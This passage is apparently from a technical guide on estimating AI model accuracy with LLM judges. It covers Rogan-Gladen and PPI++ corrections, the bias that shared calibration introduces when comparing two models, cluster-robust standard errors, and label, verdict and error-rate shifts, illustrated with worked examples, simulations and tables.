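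An evaluator can't list every property that might affect a judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes multicalibration as a partial answer. This method adjusts the judge's stated confidence so that it is approximately right within each of many overlapping groups, and it reduced errors even for groups not specified when fitting it. Multicalibration improves the verdicts but doesn't replace the correction, and the confidence interval needs separate labels from those used to fit it.

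To test for this problem, a simulation should assign each artificial item to a group and draw the judge's verdict from that group's error rates. It should record coverage for each group as well as overall, because adequate coverage for the overall mean is no evidence of adequate coverage within the groups.

### Two models, one calibration set

The model that wrote an answer is also a property of the item. But people running evaluations often have human labels for an existing model and want to compare it with a new one that has none. The Rogan-Gladen correction lets them reuse the old labels if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

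Suppose they are slightly different. Model A is right 70% of the time and model B 75%. The judge has equal sensitivity and specificity for each model, 0.65 for A and 0.675 for B, so J is 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B. The expected scores are

A: 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.560

B: 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.325 = 0.5875

Correcting both with A's error rates gives

A: (0.560 + 0.65 − 1)/0.30 = 0.700

B: (0.5875 + 0.65 − 1)/0.30 = 0.792

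The estimated gap is 0.092, nearly twice the true gap of 0.05. The estimate for A is right and all of the error is in B. Fiedler derives a general formula for it:

bias for B = [θ_B × (B's sensitivity − A's) − (1 − θ_B) × (B's specificity − A's)] / J_A

Here the error in the comparison is (0.75 × 0.025 − 0.25 × 0.025)/0.30 = 0.042. Because the correction divides by J = 0.30, a difference of 2.5 points in each error rate produces a 4.2-point error in the comparison.

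More verdicts lower the interval's coverage. If A's error rates are known exactly, a 95% interval for the gap has about 91% coverage with 1,000 independent verdicts per model and about 57% with 10,000.

The uncorrected gap in this example is 0.0275, which is closer to the truth than the corrected one. Li explains why with a decomposition. Let D be the true gap and δ the numerator of the formula above, which is how much the judge's score for B rises because it treats B differently. Then

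error of the uncorrected gap = δ − (1 − J_A)D

error of the gap with shared calibration = δ/J_A

The second term of the first line is the amount by which an imperfect judge shrinks the true gap. Shared calibration removes this shrinkage but magnifies δ. When two models are close, D is small and there is little shrinkage to remove, so the correction can easily make the error larger. Here δ is 0.0125, and the error is −0.0225 without the correction and +0.042 with it.

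In the next table, A's J stays at 0.30 while the judge gets progressively better at judging B. The true gap is 0.05 in every row.

| J for B minus J for A | Uncorrected gap | Gap with shared calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.092 |
| 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.217 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.300 |

If the judge is better at judging the weaker model, the comparison can rank the two models in the wrong order. With J at 0.40 for A, the weaker model, and 0.30 for B, the expected scores are 0.580 and 0.575, and the shared correction puts B about one point behind A.

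The shared correction can't fix a wrong sign, because specificity cancels when the two estimates are subtracted, leaving the uncorrected gap divided by Ĵ. For any judge that appears better than chance, the corrected gap has the same sign as the uncorrected gap and is larger in magnitude.

Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the calibration set is still shared. The weight λ then has to correct for the difference in accuracy between the two models, and Fiedler shows that only the Rogan-Gladen weight, 1/J, does.

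### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated comparisons of two models with a true gap of 0.05, using a judge whose sensitivity equaled its specificity on each model. One set of runs varied J for the first model and kept it 0.05 higher for the second. Another fixed J at 0.30 for the first model and raised the difference in J between the models from 0 to 0.30. The simulations tested the uncorrected gap, Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration, and both Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ with separate calibration for each model.

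In the first set of runs, Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration undercovered even at moderate values of J, and the undercoverage worsened as J fell, as the formula predicts. With accuracies of 0.70 and 0.75, the bias would be 0.0125/J, or about one percentage point at J = 0.9 and more than 12 at J = 0.1. PPI++ with separate calibration stayed near 95% coverage throughout. Rogan-Gladen with separate calibration avoided most of the bias, but its estimates were too variable for it to be competitive.

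In the second set, the bias of shared Rogan-Gladen grew steadily with the difference in J. At a difference of 0.30, it had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected gap. PPI++ was again stable.

These simulations favour separate calibration, as Fiedler acknowledges, because the artificial data match its assumptions. They also leave out some ways for shared calibration to fail. When sensitivity and specificity are equal for each model, the bias formula reduces to

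bias for B = (θ_B − 0.5)(J_B − J_A)/J_A

This is zero when B is right half the time, so a simulation with accuracies near 50% would make shared calibration look safe. The simplification also excludes a judge that is only more lenient towards one model. Suppose A and B are both right 70% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75 for A but 0.80 and 0.70 for B. J is 0.50 for both models, but the shared correction gives B an estimated accuracy ten percentage points higher than A's. A coverage check for model comparisons should therefore vary sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

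### The MMLU-Pro study

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Fiedler gave them each question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and asked whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key showed which answers were correct, so no human labelling was needed.

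A random third of the questions in each subject formed the calibration set, and the rest formed the test set. Shared Rogan-Gladen used only Qwen's calibration labels, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma a new one.

In biology, Gemma was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, a true gap of +0.048. The estimates, with 95% bootstrap intervals, were:

| Method | Calibration labels | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
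|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | None | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | Qwen only | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | Both models | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| PPI++, separate | Both models, half the questions | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | 0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
| PPI++, separate | Both models | 0.142 (0.090 to 0.195) | 0.133 (0.082 to 0.185) |

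Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The uncorrected comparison therefore favoured Qwen by 13 points, although Qwen was somewhat worse. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 increased the gap to 33 points, with an interval well above zero, so a reader would wrongly conclude that Qwen was far better.

PPI++ got the direction right, but three of its four intervals lie entirely above the true gap. Fiedler takes this as a sign that even PPI++ is unreliable when the judge is very poor, which may be too pessimistic. With a poor judge, PPI++ relies on the labels, which are still a random sample, and its coverage in the simulations stayed near 95% at low J. All four intervals also come from the same split of the questions, so if Gemma did unusually well on the calibration third, all four would be too high.

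Measured coverage also depends on the target the intervals are meant to contain. Fiedler uses accuracy on the test questions, which is itself a sample average with its own sampling error. When a judge adds almost no information, a 95% interval based on a labelled third of the data should contain the average of the other two thirds only about 89% of the time.

These intervals come from a single split, so they illustrate how large the errors can be but do not measure coverage. Measuring coverage would take many random splits.

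The results for math are in some ways more worrying, because nothing looked wrong in advance. The two models were almost tied, with a true gap of +0.003. J was moderate for both models, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. Yet shared Rogan-Gladen estimated the gap as −0.089 and −0.057, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ estimates were within about one point of the true gap, and all the PPI++ intervals contained it.

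In law and engineering, the judges' errors cancelled again, this time between models. In law, the judge Mistral Large scored Gemma at 72% and Qwen at 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Both scores were 39 points too high, so the uncorrected gap between the models was almost exactly right. In engineering, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored both models about 15 points too low, and the uncorrected gap was again right. An evaluator who checked only the gaps would have missed these large errors in both models' scores.

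### Why better models can be harder to judge

Differences between models also appear outside MMLU-Pro. Li studied 35 coding agents that used the same simple software framework with different language models or settings. Each agent tried to fix the same 250 software problems, and tests showed which fixes worked. Three judges then assessed the fixes without running them.

GPT-6 Sol accepted from 2% to 69% of failed fixes, depending on the agent that wrote them, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted from 7.5% to 95%. Stronger agents produced more convincing failures. Even when agents were compared on the same problems, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judge's tendency to accept its failures averaged 0.82. Judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful fixes, but this increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling those agents' successes from their failures.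 Li later found the same pattern in eight agents built on another framework.

This is a problem for the usual practice of calibrating a judge on the current version and then using it to evaluate the next. Across 20 pairs of versions and three judges, the average error of the uncorrected comparison was 3.8 percentage points. Correcting the new version's results with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

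Some of that increase could come from noise, since dividing by a small J also magnifies sampling error. Li checked for this on a separate set of web agents by simulating judges that treated every agent alike. Shared calibration left the average error about the same or slightly lower in those simulations, but raised it by 55% with the real judges. This kind of simulation is a useful control whenever a correction seems to make things worse.

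### Calibrating each model separately

This can be fixed by labeling some of each model's own answers and running PPI++ separately for each model. In the worked example, 100 labels and 1,000 verdicts per model give the gap a standard error of 0.061. Shared Rogan-Gladen has a standard error of 0.074 even if A's error rates are known exactly, and is also biased. Separate calibration can therefore be more precise for the same number of verdicts, and Fiedler found that it performed well even when the two models had to split the shared method's label budget.

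The drawback is that every new model needs new labels. At $5 per label and 100 labels per model, comparing ten models costs $5,000, while one shared set costs $500 and can be reused for the next release.

Labelling both models on the same tasks saves some of this money. Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so much of the noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts their results task by task. But the judge then has less to contribute. Li shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the judge's gain in effective sample size for a single model must be multiplied by

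(1 − r)/(1 − r_e)

to get the gain for a comparison, where r is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes on a task and r_e is the correlation between the judge's errors. If r is 0.6 and r_e is 0.2, the gain is halved. With 80 labelled coding tasks, adding the judge made the interval for a comparison only 5% narrower. At that point the evaluator is paying for something close to a human-only comparison.

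If there are no labels for the new model, an evaluator has to assume something about how the judge's bias carries over. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, assume that the bias depends on measurable features of the responses, such as length and formatting. They learn the relationship from older models that have both human and judge comparisons, then apply it to the new one. This assumption is weaker than identical error rates because it allows the new model to write longer answers than the old ones. It still requires that similar answers appear in the old data. The features must also capture all of the bias, which they would not do if the new model's mistakes were more persuasive in some unmeasured way.

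A few labels for the new model can at least test the assumption. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes such a test for calibration shared between several systems. The test flagged a deliberately unhelpful system, the only one for which the shared calibration failed and the intervals slightly undercovered.

### What J and the difference in J can detect

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model and the difference in J between the models, each with a confidence interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, as it did in biology, shared calibration is hard to defend.

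An interval that includes zero is much weaker evidence. In the worked example, J differs by 0.05, but 200 labels per model would estimate that difference only to within about 0.21. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 7,000 labels per model, and an evaluator with that many labels would not need a judge.

The difference in J can also miss the problem, because leniency raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and the two changes can cancel. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, but its sensitivity was about five points higher, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Shared Rogan-Gladen still estimated a gap of +0.208 when the true gap was +0.012. It would be better to put the estimated error rates into the bias formula and report the resulting bias with its own interval,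 since this bias is what distorts the comparison.

Both diagnostics need labels for every model, which removes much of the saving that made shared calibration attractive. Fiedler suggests collecting these labels once for a given judge and set of models, then sharing calibration in later evaluations. Li's results suggest that a check on old versions may be weak evidence about a more capable new one.

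Fiedler also gives a checklist for reports:

1. State what is being estimated, whether the scores are corrected, and how.
2. Treat the accuracy of one model and the comparison of two as separate problems.
3. Say whether the models share calibration labels, justify it if they do, and give the number of labels.
4. Give confidence intervals and explain which sources of randomness they include. For comparisons, resample both models' answers to a question together.
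5. Report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, report the difference in J, with an interval.
7. If the diagnostics look bad, make a weaker claim. Don't pick the method with the most favourable estimate.

The advice is for judges that return one of two verdicts. Both diagnostics use only the calibration labels, so they can't detect a difference between the calibration and test sets for the same model.

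## Testing with clustered data

Every interval so far has treated the items as independent draws, but evaluation items often come in groups, called clusters. A cluster might be the turns of one conversation, which share a user and a topic, or several questions about one passage, or repeated runs of one prompt. If a chatbot misunderstands a user at turn three, it will probably still be wrong at turn four, so a label on the fourth turn adds less information than a label from a new conversation. Clustering usually leaves the estimate unbiased but makes the ordinary standard error too small.

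### How much the variance grows

Suppose each label has variance σ², and any two labels from the same group have correlation ICC, the intra-cluster correlation. The sum of k labels from one group has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)ICC·σ², because each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ICC·σ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the group's mean, and averaging over G independent groups divides it by G:

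Var(mean) = [σ²/(Gk)] × [1 + (k − 1)ICC]

The first factor is the variance for Gk independent items. The second is the variance inflation, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For groups of five with an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the true standard error is √3 = 1.73 times the reported one. A nominal 90% interval then extends only 1.645/1.73 = 0.95 true standard errors on each side and covers the true value about 66% of the time.

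| Group size | ICC = 0.01 | ICC = 0.1 | ICC = 0.5 | ICC = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 84% | 66% | 54% |
| 10 | 88% | 77% | 52% | 40% |
| 50 | 82% | 50% | 26% | 18% |

The number of groups doesn't affect these figures. Collecting twice as many conversations narrows the interval but leaves its coverage at 66%. Adding turns to the same conversations lowers the coverage.

If groups differ in size, k in the formula becomes Σk²/Σk, the average size of the group that a randomly chosen item belongs to. For example, if half of the conversations have two turns and half have 18, this value is 16.4, although the average conversation has ten turns.

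Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the inflation for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages. The last column shows values calculated from Miller's ratios using the normal distribution.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | True standard error ÷ ordinary one | Implied coverage of an ordinary 95% interval |
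|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 93% |

The "true" standard errors here are also estimates, but there are enough groups to make them fairly reliable. Based on them, DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions would.

### The judge's errors can cluster too

If annotators label each group either completely or not at all, the two parts of the PPI estimate (the judge's mean on the test set and its average error on the calibration set) come from different groups, and each has its own inflation:

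Var(PPI) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (k − 1)ICC of verdicts] + [Var(error)/m] × [1 + (k − 1)ICC of errors]

An error here is the judge's verdict minus the human label. The second term usually dominates because m is small, so the correlation between the judge's errors generally matters most.

Take the earlier example with q0 = 0.7, q1 = 0.9, θ = 0.5, m = 200 and n = 1,000. Put the items in groups of five and let the labels have an ICC of 0.5. If the judge errs at the same rates in every group and makes each mistake independently, the covariance between two labels carries over to the errors multiplied by (1 − J)² = 0.16. The errors then have an ICC of only 0.11, and the verdicts have one of 0.19. The variance is

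0.00024 × 1.75 + 0.00095 × 1.42 = 0.00177

Clustering triples the labels-only variance, from 0.00125 to 0.00375. It can also make a mediocre judge much more useful. PPI's variance was only 5% lower than the labels-only variance when items were independent, but it is 53% lower with clustering. The 200 labels cover just 40 groups, and the judge's verdicts on 200 more groups help show whether those 40 were typical.

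That advantage depends on the judge's errors being independent from turn to turn. If the judge accepts a false premise at the start of a conversation, it may misjudge every turn that follows. If verdicts and errors both have an ICC of 0.5, the PPI variance triples as well, and PPI is again only 5% better than the labels alone.

Clustering also changes the best weight, λ, for PPI++. When the judge's mistakes are independent, clustering raises the best λ from 0.52 to 0.89. The ordinary formula would still give about 0.52, which causes no bias but raises the standard error from 0.042 to 0.046.

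### A standard error that allows for groups

*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* gives a formula that works for any pattern of dependence within groups. It also allows groups in which only some items have labels. For each group g, compute two sums:

A_g = sum over labelled items of (label − estimate)

B_g = sum over labelled items of (verdict − judge's mean) − (m/n) × the same sum over unlabelled items

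The judge's mean is taken over all items. The standard error and the weight are then

standard error = √[Σ(A_g − λB_g)²] / m

λ = Σ(A_g B_g) / Σ(B_g²)

In practice one computes the plain PPI estimate first, uses it to find λ, and then computes the final estimate.

The formula adds up the deviations within a group before squaring. Three labels in a group that are each 0.5 above the estimate contribute 1.5² = 2.25, whereas squaring each deviation separately would give a total of 0.75. If items in a group are unrelated, the products of different items' deviations cancel on average, so the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

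The intervals' coverage approaches the nominal level as the number of groups grows. This requires that the groups be drawn independently and that an item's chance of being labeled not depend on its content or its verdict.

A simulation also has to check coverage against the same estimand that the interval targets. These formulas estimate the mean over items, so when the items are turns, longer conversations count more. Suppose half of the conversations have two turns with a 5% failure rate and half have 18 turns with a 15% failure rate. The failure rate is then 14% per turn but 10% for the average conversation. A program that checks a per-turn interval against 10% will report poor coverage even if the interval is correct.

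### The test on television news

The paper tests the method on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese news broadcasts. The estimand is the share of the sampled footage that shows the prime minister, which is 10.9% according to human annotators. A face-recognition system serves as the judge. It misses 18% of the prime minister's appearances, so its average is 1.8 percentage points too low. Each broadcast contributes 3 to 438 frames, with a median of 18. The ICC is 0.71 for the human labels and 0.50 for the system's errors.

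Each of 2,500 repetitions draws 2,266 broadcasts with replacement and reveals some of the labels. One design labels whole broadcasts, and the other labels individual frames chosen at random across all broadcasts. Both vary the labelled share from 5% to 95%. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error of the cluster-robust estimate, in percentage points.

| Design | Share labelled | Labels only | Ordinary PPI++ | Cluster-robust PPI++ | Typical error |
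|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole broadcasts | 5% | 90% | 27% | 88% | 1.36 |
| Whole broadcasts | 25% | 94% | 26% | 94% | 0.83 |
| Whole broadcasts | 75% | 95% | 27% | 94% | 0.73 |
| Individual frames | 5% | 95% | 54% | 95% | 0.73 |
| Individual frames | 25% | 95% | 33% | 94% | 0.71 |
| Individual frames | 75% | 95% | 28% | 95% | 0.69 |

The ordinary PPI++ intervals were between a third and a sixth as wide as the cluster-robust ones. The normal curve predicts coverage of about 49% at a third of the width and 26% at a sixth, close to the observed range of 25% to 54%. The cluster-robust PPI++ intervals covered the truth in 93% to 95% of repetitions, except in the first row, where coverage was 88%. Coverage was 93% when 15% of broadcasts were labelled in full. That shortfall from the nominal 95% is small but real, because the Monte Carlo error with 2,500 repetitions is about 0.4 points.

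When annotators label individual frames, labelling more of them makes the ordinary interval worse. With 5% of frames labelled, a typical broadcast has about one labelled frame, so the labels are nearly independent. With 75% labelled, it has about 13, which mostly repeat the same information.

Correcting for clustering does not remove bias. Intervals based on the face-recognition system alone covered the true value in about 20% of repetitions, even with cluster-robust standard errors.

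### Whole groups, or a few items from each

The variance inflation shows why the two labelling designs differ. If a share μ of all items has labels and annotators pick them individually, the labels-only inflation is

1 + (k − 1) × μ × ICC

because a labelled item has only (k − 1)μ labelled neighbours on average. With groups of five, an ICC of 0.5 and a fifth of the items labelled, that gives 1.4, compared with 3 for whole groups. So 200 labels are worth about 143 independent ones if they are spread out and 67 if they come in whole groups. With exactly one label per group, the labels are independent and the ordinary labels-only interval is valid.

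In the television data, when only 5% of frames had labels, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with labelling individual frames. Labelling 5% of frames individually was about as precise as labelling roughly half of the broadcasts in full. Once half of the frames had labels, the choice of design changed the error by at most 7%.

The predictions helped most in the design that uses labels less efficiently. They cut the labels-only error by about half when up to 15% of broadcasts had full labels. When the labels were spread across all broadcasts, the predictions cut the error by at most 17%, because most of the remaining error comes from which broadcasts were sampled, and predictions for those same broadcasts can't reduce it.

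Spreading labels out may take more time per label, because someone who labels turn 12 of a conversation probably has to read the first 11 turns anyway and could label those too with little extra time. The paper gives a variance formula for comparing designs before collecting labels. The formula came within 5% of the simulated error in all 209 designs tested, but it was given the true correlations. Correlations estimated from a small pilot can be unstable enough to produce a negative variance.

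### A check that cannot fail

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of Clustered PPI++ for Mean Estimation* tests a clustered interval on 2,500 items in 500 groups, with full labels for 100 of the groups. It reports nominal coverage at every level of judge quality and concludes that the method is valid while "accounting for within-cluster correlation".

The simulated data contain no such correlation. The notebook describes its items as "randomly partitioned" into groups, and GLIDE's source code did this as of June 2026. The generator first draws 2,500 independent pairs of label and verdict, then chooses random group sizes and shuffles the group numbers across the items. Two items in the same group are no more alike than two in different groups, so the ICC is zero.

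A program that discarded the group numbers and returned the ordinary PPI++ interval would pass this check, so that interval can't serve as a negative control on these data, though it would be the natural choice. The notebook's controls don't reveal the problem, because the labels-only and judge-only intervals both use cluster-aware standard errors. The judge-only interval fails as it should, but it fails because the judge is biased.

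The notebook still shows that the code removes the judge's bias and computes a sensible standard error for 100 groups of unequal size. But it can't show that the method handles dependence, which is the reason to use the method. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of Clustered PTD for Mean Estimation* also partitions its items at random.

GLIDE's tutorial *Clustered data* uses the same generator. It explains that turns in a conversation are correlated, but the 8,000 turns it simulates are independent. It labels 40 of 800 conversations, or 330 turns, and tells readers that they need only 40 conversations. If the conversations were equally long and the turns had an ICC of 0.3, those 330 turns would provide only as much information as about 104 independent ones.

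### A generator with real dependence

The simplest repair is to give each group its own failure rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, do this with a beta distribution, which produces random numbers between 0 and 1 around a chosen mean. To test a judge, the generator should let the judge's error rates vary between groups too:

```
choose theta, q1, q0, k, a, b
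for each group:
    rate = Beta(a * theta, a * (1 - theta))    # share of good items here
    sens = Beta(b * q1, b * (1 - q1))          # judge's sensitivity here
    spec = Beta(b * q0, b * (1 - q0))          # judge's specificity here
    repeat k times:
        label   = 1 with probability rate, otherwise 0
        verdict = 1 with probability sens if label = 1,
                  or 1 - spec if label = 0; otherwise 0
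```

The ICC of the labels is 1/(a + 1), so a = 1 gives 0.5 and a = 9 gives 0.1. A smaller b makes the judge's mistakes more clustered. The three beta draws are independent, so a single item has the same θ, q1 and q0 whatever a and b are. Changing a and b changes only the dependence between items, so any drop in coverage must come from that dependence.

The table applies the variance formulas to the running example, with 200 labels in 40 whole groups and 1,000 verdicts in 200 other groups. Both intervals ignore the groups and have a nominal level of 95%.

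| Generator | ICC of labels | ICC of errors | Labels only | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent items, shuffled into groups | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Group rates vary, judge's error rates fixed | 0.5 | 0.11 | 74% | 89% |
| Group rates and judge's error rates vary (b = 1) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 74% | 77% |

The ordinary intervals are negative controls, and these are the results they should give. The second row shows why varying only the group rates is not enough. Ordinary PPI looks fairly robust to clustering when the judge's error rates are fixed, but a real judge that misreads whole conversations would reduce its coverage more.

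Each repetition needs new group rates as well as new items. If the group rates stay the same across repetitions, a correct cluster-robust interval will seem too wide.

### When there are few groups

Cluster-robust standard errors are estimated from the spread between groups, so they are unreliable when there are few groups, even if each group contains many items. Even in a favourable case, with groups of equal size and normally distributed means, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 94% of the time with 30 groups, 90% with 10 and 85% with 5. With G groups, dividing by G − 1 instead of G in the variance and using a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom restores 95% coverage in this case.

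Real groups are often less favourable. In the television test, coverage fell to 88% with about 113 labelled broadcasts, probably because broadcasts differ greatly in length and the prime minister appears in only a small share of frames. Coverage dropped to 81% in a regression on the same data that compared the periods before and after a change of prime minister, where only about 15 of the labelled broadcasts came from the later period. The number of groups that are informative about the estimand is a better guide to coverage than the total number of groups. The method has no small-sample correction yet.

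Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, using group rates like those in the generator above. They drew 100 values of θ and 200 datasets for each value and sample size. Ordinary and cluster-robust intervals both undercovered when the data were few, and so did the bootstrap. A Bayesian interval based on the clustered model had close to the right coverage at every size. It takes four steps:

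1. Draw 10,000 pairs of an overall success rate θ and a concentration d, which is called a in the generator above, from broad prior distributions.
2. For each pair, compute the probability of the observed number of successes in every group.
3. Redraw the values of θ in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Take the middle 95% of the redrawn values.

This method does well partly because the simulation uses the model that the method assumes. Coverage stayed close to ideal when Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of θ, but they still drew d from the assumed distribution. That distribution has a mean of 1, which implies an average ICC of about 0.6. An ICC below 0.1 requires d above 9, which has a prior probability of about one in 8,000, so only one or two of the 10,000 draws would have an ICC that low. The interval will therefore tend to be too wide on data with mild dependence and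 few groups. An evaluator who expects a low ICC should use a prior that allows for it and run the coverage check again. The method also models only one set of outcomes, so using it with a judge would require adding the judge's verdicts and errors to the model.

### Borrowing the correlation from earlier evaluations

Another option is to estimate the ICC from other data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems made by varying the names and numbers in templates. Every simulated evaluation contained 100 problems, and only the number of templates changed. An automatic checker graded the answers, so these results involve no judge error.

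| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row. It overcovers in the first row because the draws use up much of a limited pool of templates, so the scores vary less than the formula assumes. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance (ICC 0.74), so going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

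Qiu estimated the ICC on 15 questions that the evaluation did not use, then widened the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ICC). For ten templates the factor is 2.77, which raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. This correction raised coverage to 93–98% across the concentrated designs.

The benefit was greatest on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu drew 40 tasks from eight, four, two or one of the repositories, and a bootstrap over repositories had coverage of 91%, 82%, 53% and 0%, respectively. Coverage with one repository must be 0% because every redraw returns the same tasks and the interval shrinks to a point. Widening the ordinary interval with an ICC from earlier public submissions gave coverage of 94% to 95%, and three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as ten.

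The method has limits:

- It failed for pass@16, the chance of solving a problem in at least one of 16 attempts, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.
- The pilot must not share source questions with the evaluation. Qiu's first split did share them, and it made the pass@16 results look better than they were.
- A high ICC doesn't prove that shared sources are the cause. On a third benchmark, grouping problems by subject and difficulty gave an ICC of 0.40, but an ordinary interval covered the truth 99% of the time once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

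For a judge-based evaluation, the pilot would also need human labels to estimate the ICC of the judge's errors. An old estimate may not apply to a new model, since judges can err differently on different models' answers.

### Several outputs for each input

Evaluators often ask a model each question several times because its answers vary. The runs for each question form a cluster, and treating all runs as independent makes the standard error too small. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and computing the standard error from those averages.

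Miller's example has questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of a single score is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from chance variation between runs. With K runs of each of N questions,

Var(mean) = (1/12 + 1/(6K))/N

Compared with one run per question, four runs halve the variance, but even unlimited runs would remove only two thirds of it. Reducing it further requires more questions.

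The ICC in this example is 1/3, so ten runs per question give an inflation of 4. A pooled interval is half as wide as it should be. A bootstrap can make the same mistake, depending on what it redraws. These are the expected coverages of a nominal 95% interval with ten runs per question and many questions:

| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Single outputs, ignoring which question they answer | 67% |
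| Outputs within each question, keeping the questions fixed | 55% |
| Whole questions, each with all its outputs | 95% |
| Whole questions, then outputs within each | 96% |

Redrawing whole questions is right if the estimand is performance on questions like these. The last method counts the variation between runs almost twice, because the question averages already include it. The excess is small with ten runs per question, but with two the interval is about 12% too wide. Keeping the questions fixed is correct only when the estimand is performance on exactly those questions. A simulation of that case should use the same questions in every repetition.

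For PPI, the bootstrap must resample each question with all its outputs, verdicts and human labels, and should recompute λ for each resample. Even if annotators label only some of a question's outputs, the labelled and unlabelled ones must be resampled together because their errors are related. This bootstrap accounts for variation between questions and between runs, but not for the effect of choosing another judge or rewording its prompt.

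## Testing with a shifted distribution

Human labels take time to collect, so evaluators reuse them. By then, the system may have improved, its users may ask different questions, or the vendor may have updated the judge. Lee and colleagues add that people often build calibration sets to study the judge's mistakes, while test sets reflect ordinary use. In all these cases, the calibration items do not represent the test items. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

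### What stays the same

Whether a correction survives a shift depends on which relation between verdicts and human labels stays the same.

- **Label shift:** the share of good items changes, but the judge's error rates do not. This happens if a new version of a system is right more often and the judge treats good and bad answers as before.
- **Verdict shift:** the share of accepted items changes, but an accepted item is as likely to be good as before, and so is a rejected one. This happens if annotators deliberately label more of the items that the judge rejected.
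- **Error-rate shift:** the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes, and usually the meaning of its verdicts changes too. This happens if a new system makes more persuasive mistakes.

When the share of good items changes, a judge generally can't keep both the same q0 and q1 and the same proportion of good items among those it accepts, so these are different assumptions. A judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9 accepts 60% of items when half are good, and 75% of the accepted items are good. If only a quarter of the items are good, the same judge accepts 45%, and only half of those are good.

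The Rogan-Gladen estimator remains valid under label shift because it relies on the judge's error rates, which label shift leaves unchanged. The conditional calibration estimator is suited to verdict shift. It replaces each test verdict with the human approval rate among calibration items that received the same verdict. PPI requires the judge's average error to be the same in the calibration and test sets, which is not guaranteed under either kind of shift.

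### Three shifts worked through

In each example below, the test set has a true accuracy of 0.50, m = 200 and n = 1,000. The judge has q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9 except where stated.

For label shift, let the calibration accuracy be 0.25. The judge then accepts 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45 of the calibration items, so its average error there is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. It accepts 0.60 of the test items, so PPI gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and Rogan-Gladen gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.50.

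For verdict shift, annotators label 100 accepted and 100 rejected items from the test population. They approve 75% of the accepted items and 12.5% of the rejected ones. The judge accepts 60% of test items and rejects 40%, so the estimated overall approval rate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.50.

For error-rate shift, both accuracies are 0.50 but specificity falls to 0.6 in the test set, so the judge accepts 0.65 of the test items. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.65 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.58, and PPI gives 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55.

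| Estimator | Label shift | Verdict shift | Error-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
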